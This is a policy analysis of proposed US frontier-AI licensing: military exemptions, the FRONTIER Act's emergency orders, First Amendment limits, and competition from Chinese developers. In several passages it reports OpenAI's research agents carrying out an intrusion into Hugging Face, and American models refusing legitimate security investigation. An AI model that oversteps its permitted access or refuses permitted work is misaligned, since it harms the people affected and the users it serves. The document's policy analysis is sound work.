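The European Union's AI Act exempts systems based on their use. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever carries out the work, so a private contractor gets the same exclusion as an army.

The exclusion also covers some systems that began as civilian products. Under the Act's recitals, which explain its articles, a system sold for civilian purposes falls outside the Act when somebody uses it for defence or national security (as reproduced by the consultancy DATUREX). The summary by EU-OSHA, the Union's workplace safety agency, is therefore too narrow, because it limits the exclusion to systems designed exclusively for these purposes. The seller of a civilian system still has to comply for its civilian customers. If a military system later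 moves into civilian use, the Act applies to it.

This approach handles the contractor problem better than the American one, at least on paper, because Corvane would have to meet the Act's requirements before bringing a military system to the civilian market. But somebody has to decide which purpose a system serves, and Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, points out that national security and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. A police unit might use the same software against both terrorists and burglars. It is also less clear how the exclusion treats a model trained only for a defence ministry, because the exclusion refers to AI "systems" and the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models.

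The European Union's reasons for excluding military and national security AI from its AI Act are a poor guide for Congress. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* cites the treaty article that leaves national security to the member states, and the fact that defence policy is subject to international law. The Union lacked the authority to regulate much of this work, but Congress already makes rules for the American armed forces and pays for them.

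### What the American bills leave out

Most of the American proposals neither exempt the government nor clearly include it. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework, from Senator Blumenthal's office, would license "companies". S. 2938 applies to a "person" but does not define the word. S. 5616 defines a person as "an individual or entity" but has a separate term for federal agencies, which suggests that "person" was not meant to include them. Warner's S. 5061 requires a "provider" to give access.

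Courts would probably take this silence to mean that agencies are not covered. In 2019 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a federal agency is not a "person" who can use certain procedures to challenge a patent, according to Willamette Law Online's *Return Mail, Inc. v. United States Postal Service* (2019). The Court relied on a "longstanding interpretive presumption" that the word excludes the government, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Return Mail, Inc. v. Postal Service* explains. That case was about patent challenges, but a court would probably be no more willing to find that Congress meant one department to fine another. Even a clear duty would be hard to enforce if the Attorney General had to sue the Defense Department.

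U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes closer to an explicit exemption. The July version's definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". The Commerce Secretary can issue an emergency order only on the basis of a catastrophic risk, and so could not use one to stop a danger from the Defense Department's own lawful use of a model. It is less clear whether Corvane's training run under a defence contract would count as federal activity. If it did, the exemption would cover a private company's computers and staff.

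The same bill handles secrecy better. A developer that supplies a model confidentially for security reasons may delay its public report on the model, but it must send the report to the Commerce Department's Under Secretary for AI Security by the time it supplies the model. Corvane would also have to report stolen weights or a loss of control within 72 hours, even in a secret project, because those duties do not depend on the definition of catastrophic risk.

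The table compares the results if Congress required developers to get a licence before supplying a model to anyone else. The last column assumes that the law is worded like S. 2938.

| How the department gets the model | Exemption like the Atomic Energy Act's | Exclusion like the EU's | No mention of the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its staff train it | No licence | No licence if the use is purely military or for national security | Probably no licence |
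| Corvane trains it under contract | No licence if the work is for the department's account | No licence if the use is purely military or for national security | Corvane probably needs one |
| Somebody retrains Corvane's commercial model for secret use | Only for the original model | Only for the original model | Also for the new version if Corvane retrains it, but probably not if the department does |
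| It buys Corvane's public service | Corvane already has one | Corvane already has one | Corvane already has one |

### Should the government need permission?

Supporters of an exemption argue that a review would expose secrets. Test results for a military hacking model could reveal which foreign networks it can enter, and each extra reviewer might leak them. That risk is a good reason to withhold the results from the public, but not from every outside official. Warner's bill would have the Commerce Secretary sponsor each member of its AI Risk Board, including experts from outside the government, for a Top Secret clearance, according to the U.S. Senate text. S. 5616 would have made the National Security Agency and other bodies lend staff to the reviewing office for at least a year.

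A government might also need a model urgently, for example to find the flaw that an enemy is using to shut down power stations. An emergency waiver would cover such cases. Urgency is a weak argument for exempting training, because when a run takes months, officials have time to inspect the site before it starts.

A stronger argument for the exemption is that military officers answer to the President, and a civilian regulator that could veto a defence project would be overruling officials whom voters can hold responsible. But a chain of command controls people, and it works only if senior people learn what is happening. At OpenAI, important warnings did not reach senior staff before the Hugging Face intrusion. An agency that badly wants a model is also a poor judge of whether it is safe. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it was both promoting and regulating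 nuclear power.

Government ownership does not reduce the hazards of frontier AI. Foreign spies would have strong reason to steal a military model, and one that complies with requests for attack software would be more useful to them than a commercial model that refuses. Fewer people would notice a secret model's faults, because it would have no ordinary customers to complain, no published system card, and staff who could go to prison for describing it to a journalist.

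### How private work could move into exempt projects

A government contract could let Corvane do some of its research without a licence and without moving abroad. Suppose Corvane spends a year training a model for the Defense Department. It hands over the weights, but its researchers remember which methods worked, and the company keeps some of the code. It then applies for a licence to train a civilian model and needs much less time for experiments. The licence has delayed the product, but Corvane did much of the research before it applied.

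Congress could limit this by requiring a licence whenever Corvane wanted to use anything from the exempt project elsewhere. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders already extend to any model made by modifying a banned model's weights, and to later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. A licensing law could similarly cover models derived from an exempt model in these ways, but it could not stop researchers from using what they had learned on the project in other work.

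Licensing's effect on the pace of AI development depends on how much work moves to exempt government projects and how fast those projects progress. Suppose licensing cuts private development to 80 per cent of its former pace, and progress is proportional to computing power. The table shows the overall pace after some computing power moves to exempt projects.

| Share of computing power that moves | Exempt projects run at full pace | Exempt projects run at 70 per cent |
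|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| A quarter | 85% | 77.5% |
| Half | 90% | 75% |

Secret work could well run at less than full pace, which would slow development further. New staff wait months for a security clearance, foreign researchers usually can't get one, and teams may not be allowed to share results. The full-pace column is more plausible if the government pays for more computing power, or lets companies work on their own sites with their existing staff, as it has done with test reactors.

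The contracts of 2025 look too small to cause a large shift to exempt projects. Each is worth $200 million, enough for about two training runs at the 2024 cost of training a leading model. Few companies would accept military secrecy to avoid a 45-day wait. But if no developer could meet the licensing standard, exempt projects would be the only lawful place in the country to train a frontier model, and researchers who wanted to keep working at the frontier would have a strong reason to join them.

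Outsiders might also overestimate the slowdown, because they mostly see released models. In the case where half the computing power moves to exempt projects that run at full pace, licensed development would fall to 40 per cent of its former level, but development as a whole would fall only to 90 per cent.

### Oversight without a licence

An internal review board is the easiest substitute to set up. The government already has one for software flaws its agencies discover. Through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, officials from several agencies decide whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it secret, perhaps for spying. Warner's bill would have those agencies evaluate within 90 days whether the process can handle flaws in AI systems. A similar board could review secret training runs before they began. But its members would come from agencies that might want to use the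 models, so it would probably be better at settling disputes between them than at stopping a project they all wanted.

An outside board would be more independent. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to oversee the Energy Department's weapons plants, which had operated without civilian licenses. The board has access to classified information and makes recommendations to the Energy Secretary, who can reject them but must respond publicly. A similar board for AI could make officials explain a risky decision, but it could not delay a training run unless Congress gave it that power.

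Inspectors general, who investigate waste and misconduct inside federal agencies, can read secret files and interview staff. They usually investigate after something has gone wrong. The Defense Secretary can block some of their inquiries on national security grounds but must tell Congress. A President can also dismiss inspectors general, and Trump removed about 17 in January 2025.

Congress can demand briefings, but the law lets the Pentagon limit briefings on its most sensitive programmes to a few senior members, who may have no technical staff with clearance to help them. The FRONTIER Act would send its notices of emergency orders to the Commerce and Judiciary committees, not to the committees that oversee the military and intelligence agencies.

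Control of the budget is a stronger power. Congress could forbid agencies to spend money on any training run above 10^26 operations until a cleared outside board had approved it. This would work much like a licence, and it would also cover contractors unless they paid for the run themselves. Congress could also require an annual public count of exempt runs and the total computing power they used, so that voters could see whether frontier development was moving out of the licensing authority's reach. Agencies would object that an enemy could learn something even from a total, but it would learn little from a year-old figure.

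## Court orders and constitutional limits

If an authority refused Corvane a licence, Corvane could sue, and its lawyers would probably challenge the licensing law as well as the refusal. Several 2026 proposals would instead rely on blocking orders. Developers could train and release models unless the government showed that one was dangerous, in which case an official, or a judge at the government's request, could block its training or release.

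### Emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines this as a present or impending risk that the model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", but the bill does not set a minimum probability.

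The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement, and the order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent.

Suppose Corvane receives a provisional order on 1 June. It has until 11 June to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request, so by 11 July at the latest. The Secretary must show "adequate evidence" for the order, but may choose the officer who runs the hearing. A final order issued on 11 July would last until 9 October, and the Secretary could renew it for up to 90 days at a time by making a new finding.

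Corvane could not ask a court to review the evidence until the final order. A federal judge in Washington could then set the order aside if it was unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious", which roughly means that the Secretary had no reasonable basis for it. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years.

These orders would be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This limit might not prevent another export order like the one against Anthropic, since officials could give a different reason, such as foreign espionage.

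If officials never seek a court order, the bill would hardly delay Corvane. It forbids large developers to train or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement, but this differs from a licence because officials could not reject a statement on safety grounds. Corvane could publish its report on a new model's risks on the day it released the model. The largest developers would also have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would report at least every six months, and the developer could keep releasing models between reports.

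The threat of an order might still make Corvane more careful. If it saw a 2 per cent chance of losing 130 days, from 1 June to 9 October, its expected loss would be 2.6 days, so it would be willing to spend up to that long on extra tests that removed the risk. It would accept a 45-day delay to avoid an order only if the chance of one were at least about 35 per cent. Corvane would also lose customers if an order came after launch, so it might take somewhat more care than these figures suggest.

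The Hugging Face intrusion illustrates the main weakness of this approach. An emergency order could have stopped OpenAI's research model, because the orders cover training and internal use. But the Secretary can't act on a danger that nobody has reported, and OpenAI didn't connect its own agents with the attack until four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. The Secretary would also have had to argue that an intrusion that obtained a limited amount of private data showed a risk of mass casualties or $1 billion of damage.

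Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weak safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. This would probably slow developers more than the bill as written.

### Other proposals for blocking orders

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a possible House vote on a combined AI bill in December. Trahan has since been revising the bill and may go ahead without him. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would expand incident reporting and require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. None of the changes Politico reported concerns the emergency orders.

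Trahan's changes on state law could affect the pace of development more. The July text would probably stop states from requiring approval before a developer trains or releases a model, at least if the aim was to prevent catastrophes. Under the changes she summarized on 19 November, the bill would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, Broadband Breakfast reported. A state could then apparently pass its own licensing law, although the text of the revised bill had not yet appeared in late November.

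Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would require safety frameworks and incident reports and let states adopt stronger protections. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes an emergency power to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The announcement doesn't specify who would use this power or what they would have to prove.

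*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. By 1 October, talks involving John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz had stalled. The negotiators had considered letting the government block models, subject to challenge in court, and requiring developers to give the Commerce Secretary safety evidence on request. Answering these requests would take staff time, but would delay a release only if the developer had to wait for the Secretary's response.

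Under Anthropic's draft bill, only a federal judge could halt a model, and only for an imminent risk above limits stated in the bill. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, requires the developer to stop first and argue its case afterwards. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours, so going to court need not be slow. But officials would need their evidence ready, and a judge might struggle to assess it without technical help.

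The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. Incidents during structured testing would not count, which would probably exclude the Hugging Face intrusion.

| Proposal | Who stops the model | What they must show | How fast | Delay if nobody seeks an order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk, at first on a preliminary judgement | Immediately, with court review only after a final order | Almost none |
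| Trahan's revision | Probably the same | Probably the same | Probably the same | Almost none, unless a state requires a licence |
| SAFE AI Act outline | Not specified | Serious and immediate danger | Not specified | Probably little |
| Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz talks | The government, subject to a court challenge | Unclear | Unclear | Time spent answering requests for evidence |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge | Imminent risk above stated limits | As soon as the judge agrees | Probably almost none |

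### Licences as prior restraints

The First Amendment protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", which stop speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In 1979 a district judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

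A government that requires a licence for speech has to protect applicants from unfair or endless delay. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man who had shown a film without submitting it to the state's censors. The Court required the censor to prove that a film was unlawful, and to license it or go to court within a short, fixed time. A judge then had to decide promptly. Mark and Scher, who argue that an AI licence can be lawful, add that officials need clear standards for approval and refusal.

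If these safeguards applied to AI, they would remove much of what makes a licence slow. The authority could not refuse Corvane's model just because the evidence left doubt, or delay it by leaving the application in a queue. A licence that met every safeguard would work much like Anthropic's draft, except that Corvane would have to apply and wait briefly.

But courts don't require every safeguard for every licence. In FW/PBS v. Dallas (1990), a case about licences for sexually oriented businesses, three justices thought the city did not have to go to court or carry the burden of proof, because officials were not judging particular books or films and applicants had a strong reason to fight a refusal. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that Freedman's procedures did not apply to Chicago's permits for events in parks, because the permit rules were content-neutral, meaning they did not depend on what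 anyone wanted to say.

If releasing a model counts as speech, an order blocking the release can also be a prior restraint. The FRONTIER Act could be vulnerable on this ground because it lets the Secretary stop a release for about 40 days before a judge can examine the evidence. A developer could immediately challenge this part of the law as unconstitutional but would have to wait to contest the Secretary's evidence.

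### Are code, weights and output speech?

In the 1990s the government required the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get an export licence before he published an encryption program. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that source code, the version of a program that people write and read, could be protected speech. It also found that the licensing system lacked Freedman's safeguards. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, so the ruling is not binding. The government also relaxed its rules.

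Another appeals court, the Second Circuit, agreed in Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001) that code can be speech. But it upheld an order against a website that distributed a program for decrypting DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Mark and Scher cite later rulings that allowed restrictions on nuclear reactor software and computer files for making guns. These cases suggest that the government can regulate dangerous software even if its code is partly speech.

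Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers read and discuss, but not weights. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and say the Ninth Circuit denied object code protection, but the court's 1999 ruling left that question open. Their comparison is still reasonable, since nobody can read a model's weights as text. But researchers publish weights so that others can study and change them, and a court might regard that as communication between people.

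Courts are more likely to protect a model's output. Mark and Scher expect them to treat text that someone writes with a model as that person's speech, without giving the model any rights. Readers have rights too, and in 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by mail without first asking the government for it. In May 2025, however, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech. That ruling does not bind other courts.

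### Limits on agency power

An AI licence needs clear authority from Congress even if it doesn't restrict speech. Under the "major questions" doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in West Virginia v. EPA (2022), an agency can't settle a matter of great economic or political importance without clear authorisation. In Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), the Court ruled that judges must decide for themselves what an unclear law means and no longer defer to an agency's reasonable interpretation.

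These decisions make it risky for a President to base a general licence on existing powers. Mark and Scher doubt that even the Defense Production Act would be enough, because Congress passed it to secure supplies for national defence. President Biden's 2023 order relied on that act, but nobody challenged the order in court before President Trump revoked it.

Congress could avoid most of this trouble by creating the licence itself and expressly letting the authority define technical terms. The authority would still have to justify its decisions. If it refused Corvane's model after approving Ostrin's on the same evidence, a court would probably overturn the refusal as arbitrary. Mark and Scher also advise Congress to specify when a developer becomes entitled to proceed, because taking away an entitlement requires fair procedures.

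Keeping the rules up to date may be harder. Mark and Scher describe a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period that usually lasts 30 to 60 days but can last 180, and a second review of up to 90 days. If both reviews take the full time, a new rule takes 210 to 360 days, not counting the time to draft it and answer comments. Corvane produces a new model every 180 days, so the rule could be out of date before it took effect. Congress could waive some of these steps, and agencies can skip public comment when they have good cause.

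### Could a licence survive in court?

Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing requirement could survive a First Amendment challenge even if a court decided that model weights or outputs were speech. They argue that safety tests target dangerous conduct, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, rather than opinions. A court might therefore treat the requirement as content-neutral, and the government would then have to show only that it was substantially related to an important public interest.

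If the court instead decided that officials were judging a model by what it wrote, the government would have to show that the licence was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Mark and Scher think it could. They rely on Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid people to train designated terrorist groups in peaceful ways of resolving conflicts. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. In January 2025, the Court unanimously upheld the law against TikTok's Chinese ownership. That decision also helps their case, because the justices accepted national security reasons while assuming that the law affected speech.

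The best argument against a licence is that a language model works by producing language, so officials can't regulate what it does without regulating speech. When officials test whether a model will explain how to grow a virus, they are deciding which answers the public may read. Training a model to pass such tests may also change its answers on unrelated subjects, as Mark and Scher acknowledge. On this view, a licence to offer a chatbot is like a licence to run a printing press, and the government should instead punish people who misuse information. Critics could also point out that the law in Holder banned help for named terrorist groups and left everyone free to speak independently.

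This argument is strong against a licence that tests for political bias or misinformation. It is much weaker against a test of whether a model can break into a computer network, because the break-in is not speech even though the model writes code to carry it out. Tests of biological knowledge are harder to classify, since the same answer could help a student or an attacker. Congress would reduce the legal risk by limiting these tests to whether a model gives substantial help with weapons.

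### A training licence and a ban on publishing weights

A training licence is the easier of the two to defend. Training involves running computers for months, and no reader receives anything during that time. If the law set a computing threshold and required secure buildings and isolated tests, officials would not need to judge the content of the model's output.

The First Amendment would probably allow a training licence with conditions on security. Critics could reply that the government can't suppress speech by restricting the tools people need to produce it, and in 1983 the Supreme Court did strike down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used. But that tax singled out the press, while a computing threshold could cover models built for many purposes besides writing.

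A refusal to allow training would be easier to challenge, because the authority would have to defend it with forecasts about a model that did not yet exist. A licence that no developer could obtain would be riskier still. Mark and Scher warn that, if the First Amendment protects AI, an outright ban on development would come close to a classic prior restraint. Judges might treat a standard that no developer could meet as a ban. The government would also struggle to explain how a long queue for licences improved safety.

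Congress might ban publishing the weights of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If weights are not speech, the government would need only a rational reason for the ban and would almost certainly win in court. If weights are speech, the ban would probably be too broad, because it would cover harmless models, such as one built for translation, as well as dangerous ones. A developer could still offer a harmless model as an online service, but that would not help a researcher who needed to examine the weights.

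A narrower law would be less likely to be struck down. It could require Corvane to give 30 days' notice before publishing weights. During that time the authority could ask a judge to block publication, but it would have to prove that this particular model was dangerous. This would fit Freedman well, and the short wait is easier to justify for weights than for an online service because nobody can recall published copies. For most models, though, the law would delay publication by no more than 30 days.

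Congress should also provide that the training licence stays in force if a court strikes down the rule on weights. Otherwise, a successful challenge to one part of the law could suspend all of it, and developers could train without permission during the appeals.

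## Foreign developers and openly released models

Even if a licensing law survived in court, it would bind only the developers that American officials could enforce it against. If a foreign developer overtook them, the law would have slowed American companies without slowing the world's most advanced AI for long. People who expect this outcome assume that other developers are close behind, that they face no equivalent rule, and that customers, staff and capital can move to them.

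### How close the followers are

Many of the closest followers are Chinese companies that publish their models' weights. Epoch AI measured how far such open models lag behind closed ones on its index of many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found the most recent date when the best closed model was not clearly better than that day's best open model. The average lag was four months, or six if the open model had to score higher outright. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, and closed developers don't always release their best models.

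The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested only hacking. In July, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well as an Anthropic model released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking. The two organisations used different tests, so the figures don't show whether the gap grew over the summer.

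The first premise therefore looks right, but these lags don't predict how long a follower will take to reach the leaders' present level. They measure how long ago the leaders were at the follower's present level, a distinction scaling01 draws in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. A follower with less computing power could need much longer than six months to make the progress that took the leaders six months.

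### How long a lead would last

Suppose American developers are ahead by *L* months of progress at their present pace, and a licence cuts that pace to a fraction *r* of what it was. If their rivals keep advancing at the old American pace, they catch up after *L*/(1 − *r*) months.

| American pace under the licence | Rivals start 4 months behind | Rivals start 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 20 months | 35 months |
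| 50 per cent | 8 months | 14 months |
| Halted | 4 months | 7 months |

From then on, the rivals determine how fast the frontier advances. The world's most advanced AI arrives four or seven months later than it would have without the licence. A stricter licence can't add to that delay because, on these assumptions, one country can't delay the frontier by more than its own developers' lead.

### If followers depend on copying

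The table assumes that rivals' progress doesn't depend on the leaders, which is doubtful. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. Followers make up part of the difference by copying. They can reconstruct a leader's methods, as several did within months of OpenAI's first reasoning model, or train their own models on a leading model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. Epoch AI guesses that this kind of training cuts the computing power a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold.

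If rivals always take six months to reproduce what the leaders release, they stay six months behind at any pace. If the leaders slow down, the gap in ability still shrinks, because they improve less in six months. At 80 per cent of the present pace, the average gap on Epoch AI's index would fall from 8 points to about 6.4. But the rivals would never overtake the leaders, and an American licence would slow them too. Even a licence that covered only release would make them wait longer for new models whose answers they could copy.

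Evidence is mixed on how much trailing developers depend on copying leaders. SemiAnalysis describes a cycle in which a leader pulls ahead with a new approach, then other developers work out what it did and catch up. If so, slowing the leader would delay the next advance for everyone. Interconnects argues that copying other models' answers contributed little to Moonshot's Kimi K3, which ranked third on one broad index. Yet British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, and The Decoder suggested that reliance on copying might be one reason. This is plausible, because American models refuse many hacking requests and so give few answers to copy.

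Followers probably rely on the leaders enough to slow down somewhat without them. If so, the catch-up times in the table are too short, and an American licence could delay the frontier by more than the current lead.

### Approval before launch in China

The second premise is wrong about public chatbots in China. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people have had to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). On paper this resembles registration, because the earlier rule on recommendation algorithms that it builds on lets a company file up to ten working days after launch.

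China's rules are stricter in practice, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, for which Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024. Before launching a model, a company gives officials test accounts, and it may have to retrain the model several times until they are satisfied. Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence, but it works as prior approval because officials can keep a public chatbot off the market.

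The company also submits its own safety assessment, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. Tech Jacks Solutions, a compliance site, lists more than 2,000 questions covering 31 risks, plus at least 500 that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The site estimates that filing takes three to six months, or two to three for a product that uses a model somebody else has already filed. There appear to be no official figures on waiting times. The government publishes only successful filings, and a company that falls short adjusts its model and tries again.

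Many companies do succeed in registering generative AI services in China. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* counts 302 filed services by the end of 2024, and MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025) puts the total at 439 six months later.

Epoch AI found that open models trailed the frontier by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and by four in early 2026, though not all the earlier models were Chinese. If Chinese developers had needed six months to produce each model and had to wait three to six more before starting the next, they would instead have fallen steadily further behind, working at only 50 to 67 per cent of their pace without the wait.

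Prior approval therefore need not slow a country's developers much, at least if it covers only public release. Chinese companies can train the next model while they wait, and Bit Wise suggests that some may launch abroad first. The Chinese record is much weaker evidence about the effects of a training licence. It is also weak evidence about a strict safety standard, because the Chinese tests concentrate on political content, and a developer can filter a chatbot's political content more easily than it can show that a model won't cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows how fast these companies would have progressed without the rule.

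### Beijing's draft export licences

China may also soon control what its developers send abroad. In July, The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported that officials had discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. The commerce ministry published draft rules on 16 October. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the rules would require companies to get a licence to export the weights or core technology of a model that took at least 10^26 operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), or ranks among the world's top ten on any of several measures.

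Foreign customers could still use the models online. The Standard's *China's new export curbs draw a line around its AI crown jewels* cites a source who expects China to adopt the rules by the end of the year. Developers must already register such exports, and *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered theirs by 22 October.

Chinese companies have since become more cautious. In August, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) described them as forging ahead while some American developers slowed their releases. Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* reports that by November, Alibaba had released its latest flagship model without the weights, and Tencent and Moonshot had reduced their new models' hacking abilities.

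These rules would limit what foreigners can download, but mostly wouldn't limit how fast Chinese companies train models. Training abroad may be an exception. Some Chinese developers use foreign data centres to get chips that the United States won't let companies export to China, and The Standard reports that researchers are asking whether they may still train their most advanced models there. If not, China's own licence could slow its developers more than its filing system has.

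### Customers, staff and capital

Customers can switch most easily. Mozilla's technology chief said that cheaper models are good enough for many routine tasks and can cost up to 50 times less, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Customers that need the strongest model have fewer alternatives.

Researchers have less reason to go to China. Epoch AI estimates that junior scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It also estimates that the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Licensing might make some of them leave, but they could also join an exempt government project or move to a third country.

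Investors can buy shares in Chinese companies within minutes, but those companies can't lawfully use the money to import Nvidia's most advanced chips. A licence requirement would therefore probably shift sales abroad before it shifted the ability to build frontier models, though lost sales would eventually leave American developers with less money for training.

### What a rule on American sales can cover

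Congress could require a licence for any covered model that a company offers to American users, whoever made it. In the United States, DeepSeek's online service would then face the same wait as Corvane's. Officials would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets, but they could bar American app stores and cloud companies from carrying its product.

Depending on its threshold, a licensing law could leave out Chinese developers. ChinaTalk reports that, as of 20 October, no released Chinese model had passed 10^26 training operations, and that the largest had used roughly a fifth of that. A law with only a 10^26 threshold would cover Corvane and none of its Chinese rivals. Adding a test of dangerous capability would solve the problem.

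| Case | What a rule on American sales can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign company's online service | Make the company wait before it serves Americans | Delay its sales elsewhere, or its next model |
| An American company's model, trained abroad | Make the company wait before it sells the model at home | Stop the training |
| Weights already published | Stop American companies from selling or hosting the model | Recall copies, or stop anyone from running one privately |

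If the law applied only to American sites, Corvane could avoid a training licence by moving a training run to another country, though this would not help it sell the model at home. Congress could apply the law to American companies wherever they train, or refuse to license the sale of a model whose training broke the rules. If Corvane also moved its headquarters abroad, officials might be able to control only sales. China's draft treats a transfer of technology to foreign owners as an export. Earlier this year Beijing made Meta undo its purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore.

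The rule comes too late for weights that are already public, and China's draft exempts them. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Refusing to license an American model that could do no more than this would give browser users little protection.

### Who gained from the June suspension?

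In their August letter, published by Sen. Warner's office, the five senators supported their warning about Chinese models with two examples: a Chinese lab's share price had roughly doubled after the June order, and the victim of the OpenAI agents' intrusion had to use a Chinese model to investigate because American models refused to help.

Zhipu's shares rose by as much as 48 per cent on 15 June and closed about 33 per cent higher, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu shares jump* (2026), after two American banks raised their bets on Chinese AI. The company had also begun releasing GLM-5.2 on 13 June, the day after the order. Tom's Hardware reported that within a week the model led the rankings of open models and the company was worth about $128 billion. Investors clearly expected Zhipu to gain, but the share price can't show how much of that expectation came from the suspension and how much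 from a strong new model.

There is less evidence about customers. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026) reported that developers and businesses were reassessing their dependence on American technology, which does not mean they were switching. Chinese models were already popular before June. Epoch AI noted in April that several were among the most used on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. In July, the head of the software company Kong told Axios that use of open models had surged over the past quarter because the leading models were "too expensive".

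The intrusion happened in July, after Fable 5 had returned, so it is poor evidence about the suspension. It instead supports the concern that strict safeguards can drive legitimate users to models that refuse less. A licence that required stronger refusals could drive more of them away, unless officials let developers relax those refusals for verified security staff.

To show a lasting gain, the senators would need figures on customers who left Anthropic in June and stayed away after the models came back. Nobody appears to have published any. The suspension lasted only 18 days, so many companies may have waited it out. They would be less likely to wait if licensing kept a new model off the market for six months.
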